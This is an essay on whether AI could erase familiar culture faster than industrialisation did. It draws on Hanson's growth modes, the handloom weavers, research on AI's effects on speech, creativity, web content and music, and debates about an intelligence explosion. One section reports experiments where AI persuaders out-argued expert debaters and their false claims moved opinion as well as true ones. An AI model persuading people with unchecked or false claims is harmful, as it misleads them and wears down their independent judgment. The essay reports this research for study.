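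His preferred model combines an old economy x and a new one y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). If a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. The higher a is, the more abrupt the switch. The best-fitting a for farming is 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it is 0.094, perhaps because farming and industry helped each other. Here the industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years and overtakes farming only in 2020. By 1918 growth would have moved about a quarter of the way from the old rate to the new one, so Shalizi's date would be far too early.

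Growth should then have kept accelerating through the twentieth century. In the Spectrum article, Hanson says growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, and Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes it as roughly constant since 1900. The simpler model, with its turning point in 1903, looks closer to what happened.

Hanson uses the series to ask whether such a change could happen again. If the next mode sped up growth by about the same factor as the last ones did, the economy would double every week or every few weeks. His estimates of when this would happen are much less helpful, since his preferred model gives dates from 1976 to 2120, depending on which pattern he extends.

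Two or three transitions are very few to generalise from. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes) points out that the modern speed-up could be a new mode of growth or the latest part of one continuous acceleration. Hanson finds that a single accelerating curve fits worse than his four curves, with an average error of 10% instead of 1.8%, but the four curves have many more adjustable parameters.

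The economics blog Facts and Other Stubborn Things adds that good data exist only for the period after industry arrived. It also objects, more importantly for culture, that economists miss much of what earlier societies produced, such as cathedrals and masses for the dead, if they count only what people value today. Output figures can't show which customs disappeared, even if they show that life changed quickly.

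### What happened to the handloom weavers

English cotton weavers are a better case for that, because Parliament investigated them repeatedly and historians have reconstructed their numbers and pay. The figures below are for Britain as a whole and come from *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017).

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
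| 1780 | 37,000 | None | 0% |
| 1806 | 184,000 | Hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Machines created most of these jobs before other machines destroyed them. In the early 1700s it took over 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton, and by about 1795 it took 300. Women stopped spinning at home, but employers needed weavers to use the cheap, plentiful yarn and competed to hire them. From 1793 to 1817 weavers earned almost twice what they would have if their position in the 1770s had continued.

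Allen argues that this golden age also brought about its own end. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good hand weaver managed 65. The loom could still compete because hand weaving had become expensive, mills ran longer hours, and mill owners paid women less to run the looms. Allen calculates that without the high wages, a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to be worth using, a speed engineers didn't reach for almost another twenty years.

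According to the series Acemoglu and Johnson use, a weaver earned 20 shillings a week in 1806, just over 8 shillings in 1820 and a little over 6 in 1830. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1835 that a week's income bought over 60% less food in the early 1820s than it had around 1800. They were asking for help and may have exaggerated, but people with no sympathy for them described similar poverty.

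The power loom can't fully explain the early fall in pay, since it wove only a tenth of the cloth in 1820. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, so people kept joining the trade even as pay fell, and overcrowding probably contributed to the fall. The exact timing is also uncertain, because by Allen's own estimates weavers earned much more than labourers until 1817.

A boy who started work at the loom at 15 in 1806 would have seen his pay fall by more than half by the age of 29, three-quarters of the jobs disappear by 54, and nearly all of them by 69. The trade took about forty years to shrink from its peak to almost nothing.

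The customs that went with it were mostly those of a family working together at home. Thompson describes small children winding bobbins, older ones checking the cloth for faults, and husband and wife sharing the loom. They ate when they chose, and "work did not prevent conversation or singing". Many weavers also kept "Saint Monday", an unofficial day off after Sunday. In a mill, the owner set the start and end of the working day, which could last 12 to 14 hours.

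Acemoglu and Johnson warn against idealising the earlier life, and some of it had disappeared before the weavers gave up their looms. By the 1830s many weavers were reportedly working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for a fraction of their old income. A family could still own a loom but have no time for Saint Monday, the custom of taking Mondays off. Middle-class people took up hand weaving as a hobby later, when nobody depended on it for a living.

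The historian Eric Hobsbawm thought that handloom weavers accepted near-starvation because they found factory life intolerable. That may be true of some, but most could not have found factory work, since factories had only about 11,000 weaving jobs in 1820. The evidence is clearer for those who did move. *The Condition of England and the Standard of Living*, which analyses earnings in 1835, finds that power-loom weavers required considerable extra pay to put up with high rents and poor sanitation in the towns. When it includes handloom weavers, it finds no improvement in living standards across the cotton industry until the 1840s.

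### Future shock and social acceleration

Poverty explains much of the weavers' misery. Alvin Toffler and Hartmut Rosa, writing much later, claim that fast change can also harm people simply because it is fast.

Toffler modelled "future shock" on culture shock. A traveller bewildered by a foreign country can go home, but someone whose own society has changed can't return to the old one. In *Future Shock* (1970) he argued that the strain can make people ill even if they welcomed each change. He drew on research by the psychiatrist Thomas Holmes and others, who gave points to events such as marriage, bereavement and a new job, and found that people with many points were more likely to fall ill afterwards.

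This research doesn't separate the speed of a change from its content. Losing a husband or wife would make people ill even if nothing else in their lives changed for decades. Isolating the effect of speed would require studying people whose world changed as fast as the hand weavers' did but whose incomes held up. Building labourers in Lancashire came close. By Allen's figures, their real earnings rose steadily, and by the middle of the century they earned three to four times as much as hand weavers in the same county. If they were nearly as distressed as the weavers, that would support Toffler, but earnings alone can't show how distressed they were.

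The German sociologist Rosa has a more precise theory. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2013), he distinguishes acceleration in technology, in social change and in the pace of life. By acceleration in social change he means a "contraction of the present", in which people can rely on past experience for less and less time. The three reinforce one another. New technology changes how people live, they hurry to keep up, and then they want more time-saving technology.

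In *What is Social Acceleration*, Rosa's everyday signs of acceleration include less time spent on sleep and meals, and more frequent changes of partner and home. Zantvoort explains that Rosa traces alienation, burnout and failing political institutions to the same acceleration. That is a lot to attribute to one cause, since long hours and insecure jobs could also produce burnout.

Rosa's most useful idea is to compare the speed of social change with the length of a generation. When change takes several generations, children can live by what their grandparents knew. When it takes about one generation, children have to find their own way, but the trade or marriage they choose can last for life. Rosa (2011) argues in *Terrorists and High-Speed Surfers* that the modern idea of a stable personal identity depends on this second pace. Once change happens within a generation, people can no longer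 expect to remain what they trained to be. He thinks late-modern societies have reached this point.

The weavers crossed this threshold by the 1820s, and Allen estimates that one in ten British men wove cotton in the early nineteenth century. Rosa could reply that society as a whole was still changing more slowly, and that a weaver's son might become a railwayman and remain one until he retired. That seems fair, but it means a culture would be in the condition Rosa describes only if most of its important trades and customs changed within a single lifetime.

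### Whether industry still needed people

If the Industrial Revolution counts as a singularity, then humanity can survive one and eventually grow richer, and there can be more than one. But British wages as a whole did not clearly rise until the 1830s, so someone who started work in 1800 might have waited most of a working life to benefit.

The main reply is that industry replaced particular kinds of work but still needed people. Power looms needed women and children to run them, and employment in cotton at least doubled between 1788 and 1820. Governments still needed soldiers, in enormous numbers during the First World War. Parents still raised the next generation, and people still made nearly all the songs, stories and political movements of industrial society. The weavers' grandchildren lost a familiar culture, but other people created the one they grew up in. Shalizi notes that even the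 inhuman systems on his list consisted of human minds and bodies.

This need for people helps explain the recovery. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute it to new tasks in railways, repair, design and office work, which became widespread after about 1850, and to the growth of voting rights and trade unions. A union can threaten an employer with a strike only if the employer needs its members. But being needed was not enough by itself. Britain had more handloom weavers in 1820 than ever before, and they were already poor, partly because they could not vote or legally bargain together.

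Ricardo saw that demand for labour depended on machines not replacing it completely. In 1817 he had written that no new machine "entirely supersedes the use of the labour of man". By 1821 he was willing to consider one that did, and concluded that "there would be no demand for labour". Hanson makes a similar point in the Spectrum article by comparing the tasks machines do best to a rising sea. So far most people have been able to move uphill, but if the water reached a wide plateau, the result would be much like Chace's avalanche. People moved into the teaching, nursing, research and entertainment that DeLong lists, and AI can already do parts of all of them.

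If the reply holds, the nineteenth century shows that people can lose a familiar culture and build another, but it gives little reason to think they could do so after machines had made them unnecessary. The claim that AI is bringing something worse than the Industrial Revolution would then have no real precedent, so it would have to rest on the argument from human participation and on evidence that the need for people is falling. Employment figures do not yet show such a fall.

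The reply would fail if AI left enough work that only people can do, or if people kept their income and influence through political choices even when nobody needed their labour. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that companies and governments could choose to direct AI towards new tasks for workers instead of automation and surveillance. In either case, the weavers' experience would be a good guide to what to expect. Some trades would collapse within a working life, the gains might take decades to reach the people harmed, and their grandchildren would grow up in a culture that felt ordinary to them. Human affairs "as we know them" would end in the sense Ulam reported, as they did for the weavers, but people would carry on with different ones.

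## What has been measured of AI's effect on culture

The weavers' grandchildren grew up in a culture made by other people, but a child born in 2026 will also grow up with songs, essays and conversation made by machines. Researchers have started to measure what difference this makes. Most of their results concern things that are easy to count, such as words, ideas, web pages and songs. These results can test parts of Kulveit and colleagues' case, including whether people pick up AI's habits, whether culture becomes more uniform, and how much of what people read and hear comes from machines.

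### Words that people picked up from chatbots

Early versions of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, used words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast" much more often than people did, so researchers can use these words to trace its influence. In writing, they mainly show that people are using the tool, which doesn't necessarily mean that people have learned anything from it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects several estimates, one of which implies that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) finds that words chatbots overuse became more common in news writing in most of those languages after ChatGPT's release, while matched comparison words did not.

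Unscripted speech is better evidence because people can't paste AI-generated words into a conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes after screening out scripted ones, and its recordings now run to April 2026. It compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a mix of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour, matched to the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than the comparison predicted, with a margin of error from 22% to 63%. The rise was a little over 30% in business and education podcasts and 9% in a general sample, with a slight fall in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the rise was statistically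 clear for only 13.

The same team ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. Where two words fit a picture, the chatbot always used the same one, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23% of the time if it had used the alternative. Only 15 players had noticed the pattern. The researchers chose the words at random for each player, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. But people pick up words from one another to a similar extent, and a test three minutes later can't show whether the habit lasts.

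The changes in speech are also very small. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts before and after 2022. Twenty words that AI overuses became roughly 23% more common overall, while their synonyms hardly changed. Six of the twenty became less common, including "crucial", which fell by a quarter. "Delve" went from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, a difference that could be due to chance. At 150 words a minute, that is one extra "delve" in about 80 hours of talk. The paper leaves open whether AI caused the overall rise.

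Some of the change has already reversed. Yakura and colleagues found that use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. By then many people recognised the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it much less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed common. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the problem worse, and the fall of "delve" is a small example of feedback that lessens it.

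These studies show a change in vocabulary but not a loss of culture, since anyone can still understand a person who says "delve". The experiment does support one step in Kulveit and colleagues' account, because it shows that AI can pass on a habit without people noticing. It is not known how far this extends beyond vocabulary, and both podcast studies cover only people speaking English on podcasts.

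### Whether work made with AI grows more alike

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that language models favour common phrases, opinions and ways of reasoning over rare ones because they write by predicting likely continuations of a text. Training them to give answers that people approve of narrows the range further. Users absorb the models' style, and later models learn from what those users write. The result would be a culture closer to that of well-off English speakers, whom the training data over-represents. The paper, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026, is a review that relies on other people's experiments rather than new data.

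*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 such studies with 8,214 participants in total. The work of people who used AI was 0.27 standard deviations more creative than the work of people who didn't, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 61% of people without it, and the average idea produced with AI is more similar to the others than about 80% of ideas produced without it. The diversity result is less certain because it comes from only six estimates. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reaches a similar result for product ideas, with less diversity in all 32 comparisons. Much of this research used GPT-4 or older models.

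How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native speakers of English to write metaphors and short explanations of them. Some worked alone, some received AI suggestions for both parts, and a third group wrote their own metaphors and used AI only for the explanations. Dong and Yakura then scored how close each metaphor's meaning was to the average of the others in its group, so a higher score means less variety.

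| How people wrote | Similarity among native speakers | Similarity among non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped only with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Without AI, non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers. AI suggestions made both groups' metaphors more alike and left no detectable difference between the groups. AI help with explaining the metaphors left them almost as varied as before, but the explanations became more similar in style. Independent judges generally rated metaphors written with AI suggestions as more creative, so each writer has a reason to use the suggestions even though they make everyone's work more alike.

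Dong and Yakura also had AI models imitate the participants, using details such as their age, education and first language. The best model's metaphors were only about 75% as varied as those people wrote alone. The study has not been peer reviewed, and we can't tell from a difference of 0.036 in a similarity score whether a reader would notice.

In a large experiment reported in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues showed more than 800 people ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants before they came up with their own. Seeing many AI ideas did not affect how creative each person's idea was, but it increased, rather than reduced, the variety of the whole collection. ChatGPT's ideas may have differed enough from those people had been borrowing from one another to broaden the mix.

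The danger may be that everyone draws on the same source. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds that variety falls as more people adopt the same AI agent, and that a wider range of agents can help preserve it. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) raises the concern that people could keep producing similar ideas after they stop using AI.

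Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert studied 52,000 chess players and found that AI feedback improved their play while their opening moves became more alike. Chess has survived, which shows that a practice can lose some of its variety without dying out.

Studies of academic writing give less support to the worry. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction. Their vocabulary widened by 18.9% on one standard measure, and their sentence lengths stayed as varied as before. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) finds that vocabulary in scientific writing grew faster after 2023 than expected from earlier trends. These results conflict with Sourati and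 colleagues' report that scientific style is already becoming less varied.

The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. If every author adds the same fifty words, each paper has a richer vocabulary but the papers become more alike. There is a hint of this in the CHI study, where authors shared about a tenth more four-word phrases in 2021–2025 than in the decade before.

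These experiments show some loss of human authorship when AI supplies the ideas. The loss of variety might also be a loss of value, depending on what people would have done with the missing ideas. Less variety isn't evidence that a culture is becoming unfamiliar, because a more uniform culture could be easier to recognise and take part in.

### How much machines make, and how much people take in

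Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the best estimate of AI's share of the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They analysed 5.1 million pages dating from 2019 to August 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They ran two AI-text detectors and corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often they flagged pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

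That figure includes both pages written entirely by AI and pages whose authors only asked AI to tidy the grammar. Dong and Yakura's results suggest that these two uses affect culture very differently. The figure also covers all pages online, old and new. Visokay and colleagues cite the company Graphite, which found that AI's share of newly published English articles was roughly steady from early 2025 to early 2026. The two findings are compatible. If half of new pages came from AI every year, AI's share of the whole web would keep rising towards half as older pages became a smaller part of it.

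AI text is also most common where there are probably fewer readers. Its share was 11.6% on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the European Union's, and 27.5% on the least connected, which belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. Newspapers show a similar pattern, and about 9% of 186,000 American articles from the summer of 2025 contained AI text, mostly in small local papers. AI's share of the text people read is therefore probably below 24%, but Visokay and colleagues didn't measure readership. A club's website or a town's newspaper may still matter a great deal to its readers, because few other places record their customs.

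Deezer, a French music streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand* puts this at more than half of all uploads, but Clubic's *Musique générée par IA* says that in June 2026 AI tracks passed half only at peak times.

Few people listen to AI music. Dünya's *Müzik sektöründe yapay zekâ dolandırıcılığı patladı* reports that AI tracks account for 1–3% of listening on Deezer, and that in 2025 up to 85% of those plays were fake, compared with about 8% across the whole catalogue. Most of the fake plays came from bots that people run to collect royalties. If AI's share is 3% and 85% of it is fake, genuine listening to AI music makes up 0.45% of all plays, or about one in 220. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) also reports that AI music made up less than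 3% of plays this spring, most of them fraudulent.

However, Deezer helps keep the number low by leaving fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations. It has excluded more than 42 million so far (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Listening could be higher on services that recommend such tracks. Of more than 53,000 subscribers who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% already had at least one AI track in their library. In a survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, 74% of people who stream music thought they had no AI tracks in their library (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*).

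These are two different groups of people, and one track may be a tiny part of a library. Deezer also has an interest in the subject because it promotes its own detection tool. Still, Clubic reports that 97% of people failed a blind test on telling AI tracks from human ones.

People therefore produce a much smaller share of new text and music than they used to, but their share of what reaches an audience has fallen far less. On Deezer, people still control the selection, but this depends more on the company's policy than on listeners' taste, since listeners who can't recognise an AI song can't avoid it by themselves.

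### Persuasion by text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that tested influence more directly. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The figures below show how far each kind of persuader moved opinion compared with a chat about something unrelated.

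| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, in the first two experiments | 13.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Even then, none of them did better than the AI's average.

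AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

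In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average gift by 21p. Canvassers whose firm had fundraised for the charity for seven years raised it by 7p.

Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be due to chance. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. But someone who talks to a chatbot every day has new conversations before the effect of earlier ones fades, and no experiment has yet measured the effect of repeated conversations.

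The study shows that AI could take influence away from people who persuade for a living. It doesn't show people in general losing influence, because the researchers chose which side the AI argued for. A campaign that used AI the same way would shift influence from canvassers to whoever owned or paid for the system. Human influence as a whole would fall only if AI systems also determined which positions they promoted. Outside a paid study, it would be harder to get people to spend 15 minutes in a text conversation with a stranger.

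### Attachment to machines

AI's effect on relationships is harder to measure than its effect on music. A survey can show how many people talk to an AI companion, but some of them do it instead of seeing friends, some do it as well, and some have no friends to see. AI causes the kind of loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe only when it replaces friends. A child who grows fond of a robot at home might still play with other children as much as before. To learn whether AI is replacing other relationships, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and record who else they spend time with.

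The music and persuasion research offers some mixed, indirect evidence. In Hackenburg and colleagues' charity experiment, people rated AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers. But Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that people replay AI songs they like but have "much less attachment to AI artists". Neither observation is about a lasting relationship, since a typical charity conversation took ten minutes and Lanternier was giving a general impression. They suggest that people can enjoy a machine's company or its music without caring much about the machine, which is a change but not clearly a loss.

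### What a better measure would track

None of this research measures the loss of a whole way of life, and most of it wasn't designed to. Researchers counted things separately, but a practice combines many of them. The boiler apprentice's trade includes vocabulary, tools, jokes, a manner with customers and an older colleague to learn from. All of that could disappear without affecting how many web pages contain AI text. Many of the experiments lasted less than an hour, and the longest follow-up in the persuasion studies was ten months. ChatGPT is four years old, so nobody has yet grown up with it and then taught a child of their own.

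A better measure would track how many people of a given age can carry out a named practice, such as writing a letter of condolence without help, over time. If surveys found that 60% of people aged 25 to 34 could do this in 2026 and 45% of people that age could in 2036, the survival ratio would be 45/60, or 0.75. This is equivalent to a compound decline of about 2.8% a year. At that rate, only about a quarter of people aged 25 to 34 could write such a letter by 2056.

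The comparison has to be between people of the same age in different years. Comparing 30-year-olds with 60-year-olds in a single year would confuse practices that are dying out with those that people learn later in life. Many people, for example, write their first letter of condolence in middle age.

To distinguish the different kinds of loss, researchers would need to ask several questions about each practice.

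| Question | What a decline over time would suggest |
|---|---|
| Do you recognise this practice, and could you take part in it? | Loss of familiarity |
| Did people devise the way you do it now? | Loss of human authorship |
| If you and others wanted to do it differently, could you change it? | Loss of human influence |
| Does it, or whatever has replaced it, serve you well? | Loss of value |

They should also ask who taught each person, because a young repairer who learned the trade from a machine could still pass a test of skill.

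The choice of practices could easily decide the result. People in their sixties would tend to list things they did when they were young, and such a list would show decline in almost any period. Researchers should therefore ask each age group to name its own practices, including new ones, and fix the list before collecting any data. They should also report the result for each practice, not just an average.

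It would be harder to show that AI was responsible, since practices were dying out long before it existed. Researchers could compare trades or regions that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late. They could also use Yakura and colleagues' method to compare each practice with a mix of others that AI hardly affects but that had been declining at the same rate. People may overestimate their skills, so some would have to demonstrate them. Researchers would also have to decide in advance whether a letter that AI drafted and a person signed counts as the same practice.

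The first survey would have to be done soon, because nobody will be able to find out in 2036 what 25-year-olds could do in 2026. If people were already giving up 5% of their remaining practices each year, about 40% would be gone by the time the second survey could detect the loss.

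## Whether cultural loss would come before an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion might already have happened by 2036, when a second survey could first show how many practices had disappeared. Whether it would come before the slower loss of familiar culture depends mainly on whether AI laboratories can advance far ahead of everyone else, and there are good arguments on both sides.

### If the laboratories get there first

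An AI company can automate its own research without persuading anyone else to change how they work. Its staff can use a new model as soon as it is ready, and a computer can check much of what the model produces. Hospitals and heating firms have neither advantage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. Almost all of the new workers would be AI systems.

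Slow uptake elsewhere might not protect old ways of working for long after that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the argument that very capable systems could adapt to each organisation, solve the problems that hold up their own use and learn on the job. A firm that would now spend two years reorganising itself around AI could then have the AI do it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects a self-improvement loop to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce systems so capable that present estimates of AI's limits would no longer matter.

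Physical work would be automated later. In his interview with the Darden School of Business, Korinek says he expects physical labour to become more valuable once AI does the mental work, which would give companies a huge incentive to improve robots. He doesn't know whether the takeoff would last days or years.

Sam Altman also puts the explosion first, but expects daily life to change gently. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and described scientists' use of AI to speed up AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Yet he expected people in the 2030s to still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He argued that people quickly get used to each advance and want the next, so a transformation that looks enormous from a distance feels manageable to the people living through it.

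Altman says that gradual changes will have "amounted to something big" in a few decades, which is close to the claim that a culture can disappear through many small changes with no single event to mark it. He regards the result as a gain because he expects people to find new things to do and to keep caring about one another more than about machines. But his examples of what will last, such as swimming in lakes, could survive even if people lost their trades, their schools and most of their manners.

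In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Sam Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* tries to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't. Altman's essay also suggests that living through the change will be manageable, which is hard to reconcile with its suggestions that AI might do a decade's research in a month and that robots could build more robots.

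### Reed's case that deployment comes first

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that this would quickly produce superintelligence in everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He argues that an AI system improving itself in isolation could only aim at tests, so its scores would climb while it learned little that worked outside the laboratory.

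He starts by observing that AI systems get good at what they practise. They can outscore law graduates in the bar exam while still being far from able to work as lawyers. Companies now improve them by building practice environments, and one supplier, Mechanize, describes an engineer spending about a week on each one to fix a single failure. If general ability followed automatically from skill at programming, companies would have little need to fix failures one at a time.

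For most jobs, AI systems have nothing to practise on. The internet contains a vast number of computer programs, which are the programmers' work itself. For negotiating, it has plenty of advice but hardly any step-by-step records of what negotiators did and what happened next. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Defenders of the intelligence explosion often reply that future systems will learn far more from each example, but that wouldn't help if there were no examples.

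Simulated practice has two problems. The first is that a laboratory can't easily tell whether success in a simulation would hold up in practice. On SWE-Bench, a programming test, the people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. The second is that some of the necessary information doesn't exist until people act. No simulation can discover how many customers would pay to have an old boiler patched, because that depends on choices they haven't made yet. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring out knowledge nobody could have collected beforehand.

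He also doubts that an AI system could leave the data centre knowing little about the world and learn everything on arrival, because researchers would need a wide range of real problems to tell whether one learning method was better than another.

If Reed is right, AI will have to spend years in shops, schools and factories before it surpasses people at most things. By then, apprentices would be learning from it and customers would be dealing with it. Much of the replacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe could therefore happen before superintelligence. Reed doesn't discuss culture, but he says the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years.

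One gap in his argument is that AI research supplies plenty of good signals to learn from, so the narrow skills that Cunningham and colleagues describe could still improve rapidly. That would be an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, even if AI remained poor at running a restaurant. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites self-play in the game of Go as evidence for rapid self-improvement. Go also supplies a good signal, because the rules determine who has won, so a program can learn from playing itself.

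The other gap is how much deployment AI needs. Records from a few hundred heating firms might be enough for it to learn boiler repair, leaving the customs of thousands of other firms intact until the finished system reached them. Reed mentions that an AI company could build its own factories and have workers wear cameras, but he objects that this would be slow and expensive. He is probably right, though it would change far less of the surrounding culture than putting AI in every workplace.

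### If both are slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think AI has to learn from being used, and they conclude that its effects will take decades. *AI as Normal Technology* divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals begin to use them, and organisations, laws and norms then adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and slow adoption also slows the technology's development because developers learn less from its use. The paper's example is self-driving cars, which took decades.

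The last stage is often the slowest. Electricity brought no measurable gain in productivity for decades after its introduction, and *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that many firms will need years or decades to redesign their work around AI. Jobs can also be harder to automate than the tasks that make them up. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan reports that the profession was instead projected to grow for decades, although nobody seems to have identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI.

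In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement wouldn't remove the limits imposed by regulations, habits and institutions, since these lie outside the AI system. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement would make this more likely.

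*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects can arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right, because both a normal technology and the early part of an intelligence explosion would look like a slow start from outside.

Slow economic change also doesn't guarantee slow cultural change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker can use AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. So can an apprentice with a phone, or a teenager who wants someone to talk to at night. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges that AI companions surprised most observers, but warns against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

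If they are right, a familiar culture could eventually disappear, but practices would be less likely to change faster than a generation could learn them and pass them on.

Steve Newman, who writes about AI for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, agrees with much of this about the next few years but not about the next fifty. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* argues that a small difference can matter enormously at a threshold. A virus dies out if each patient infects 0.9 other people on average, but it can spread through a population if that number is 1.1. Newman thinks the threshold for AI is adaptability, which AI would cross once it learned new work faster than displaced workers could.

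He imagines ten thousand robots landing on Ceres, a large asteroid, in 2055. Their number doubles every year for ten years and then every six months for another ten, reaching about ten trillion by 2075. They need no permits and take nobody's job, so the usual barriers to change don't apply. One reader replied that AI isn't improving by becoming more adaptable. When a model can't do a task, people usually have to wait for a better one, as the reader's father did when he wanted to transcribe old handwriting.

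Newman describes a future that begins with ordinary automation, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, and could end in an intelligence explosion, like Good's. Automation could change the culture during the several decades before any explosion. His account therefore gives some support to the view that cultural loss comes first, although he isn't arguing for it.

### Two speeds that are hard to compare

METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this length doubles roughly every four months, so it would roughly quadruple in eight. Companies adopt AI much more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (August 2026), reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on one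 Census Bureau question.

If firms kept adding half a percentage point a month, it would take almost ten more years to reach 80%. That is enough time for the length of tasks AI can complete to double 29 times, from 16 hours to about four million working years for a person. Nobody could test, or perhaps even describe, tasks that long. METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current set of tasks can't support them.

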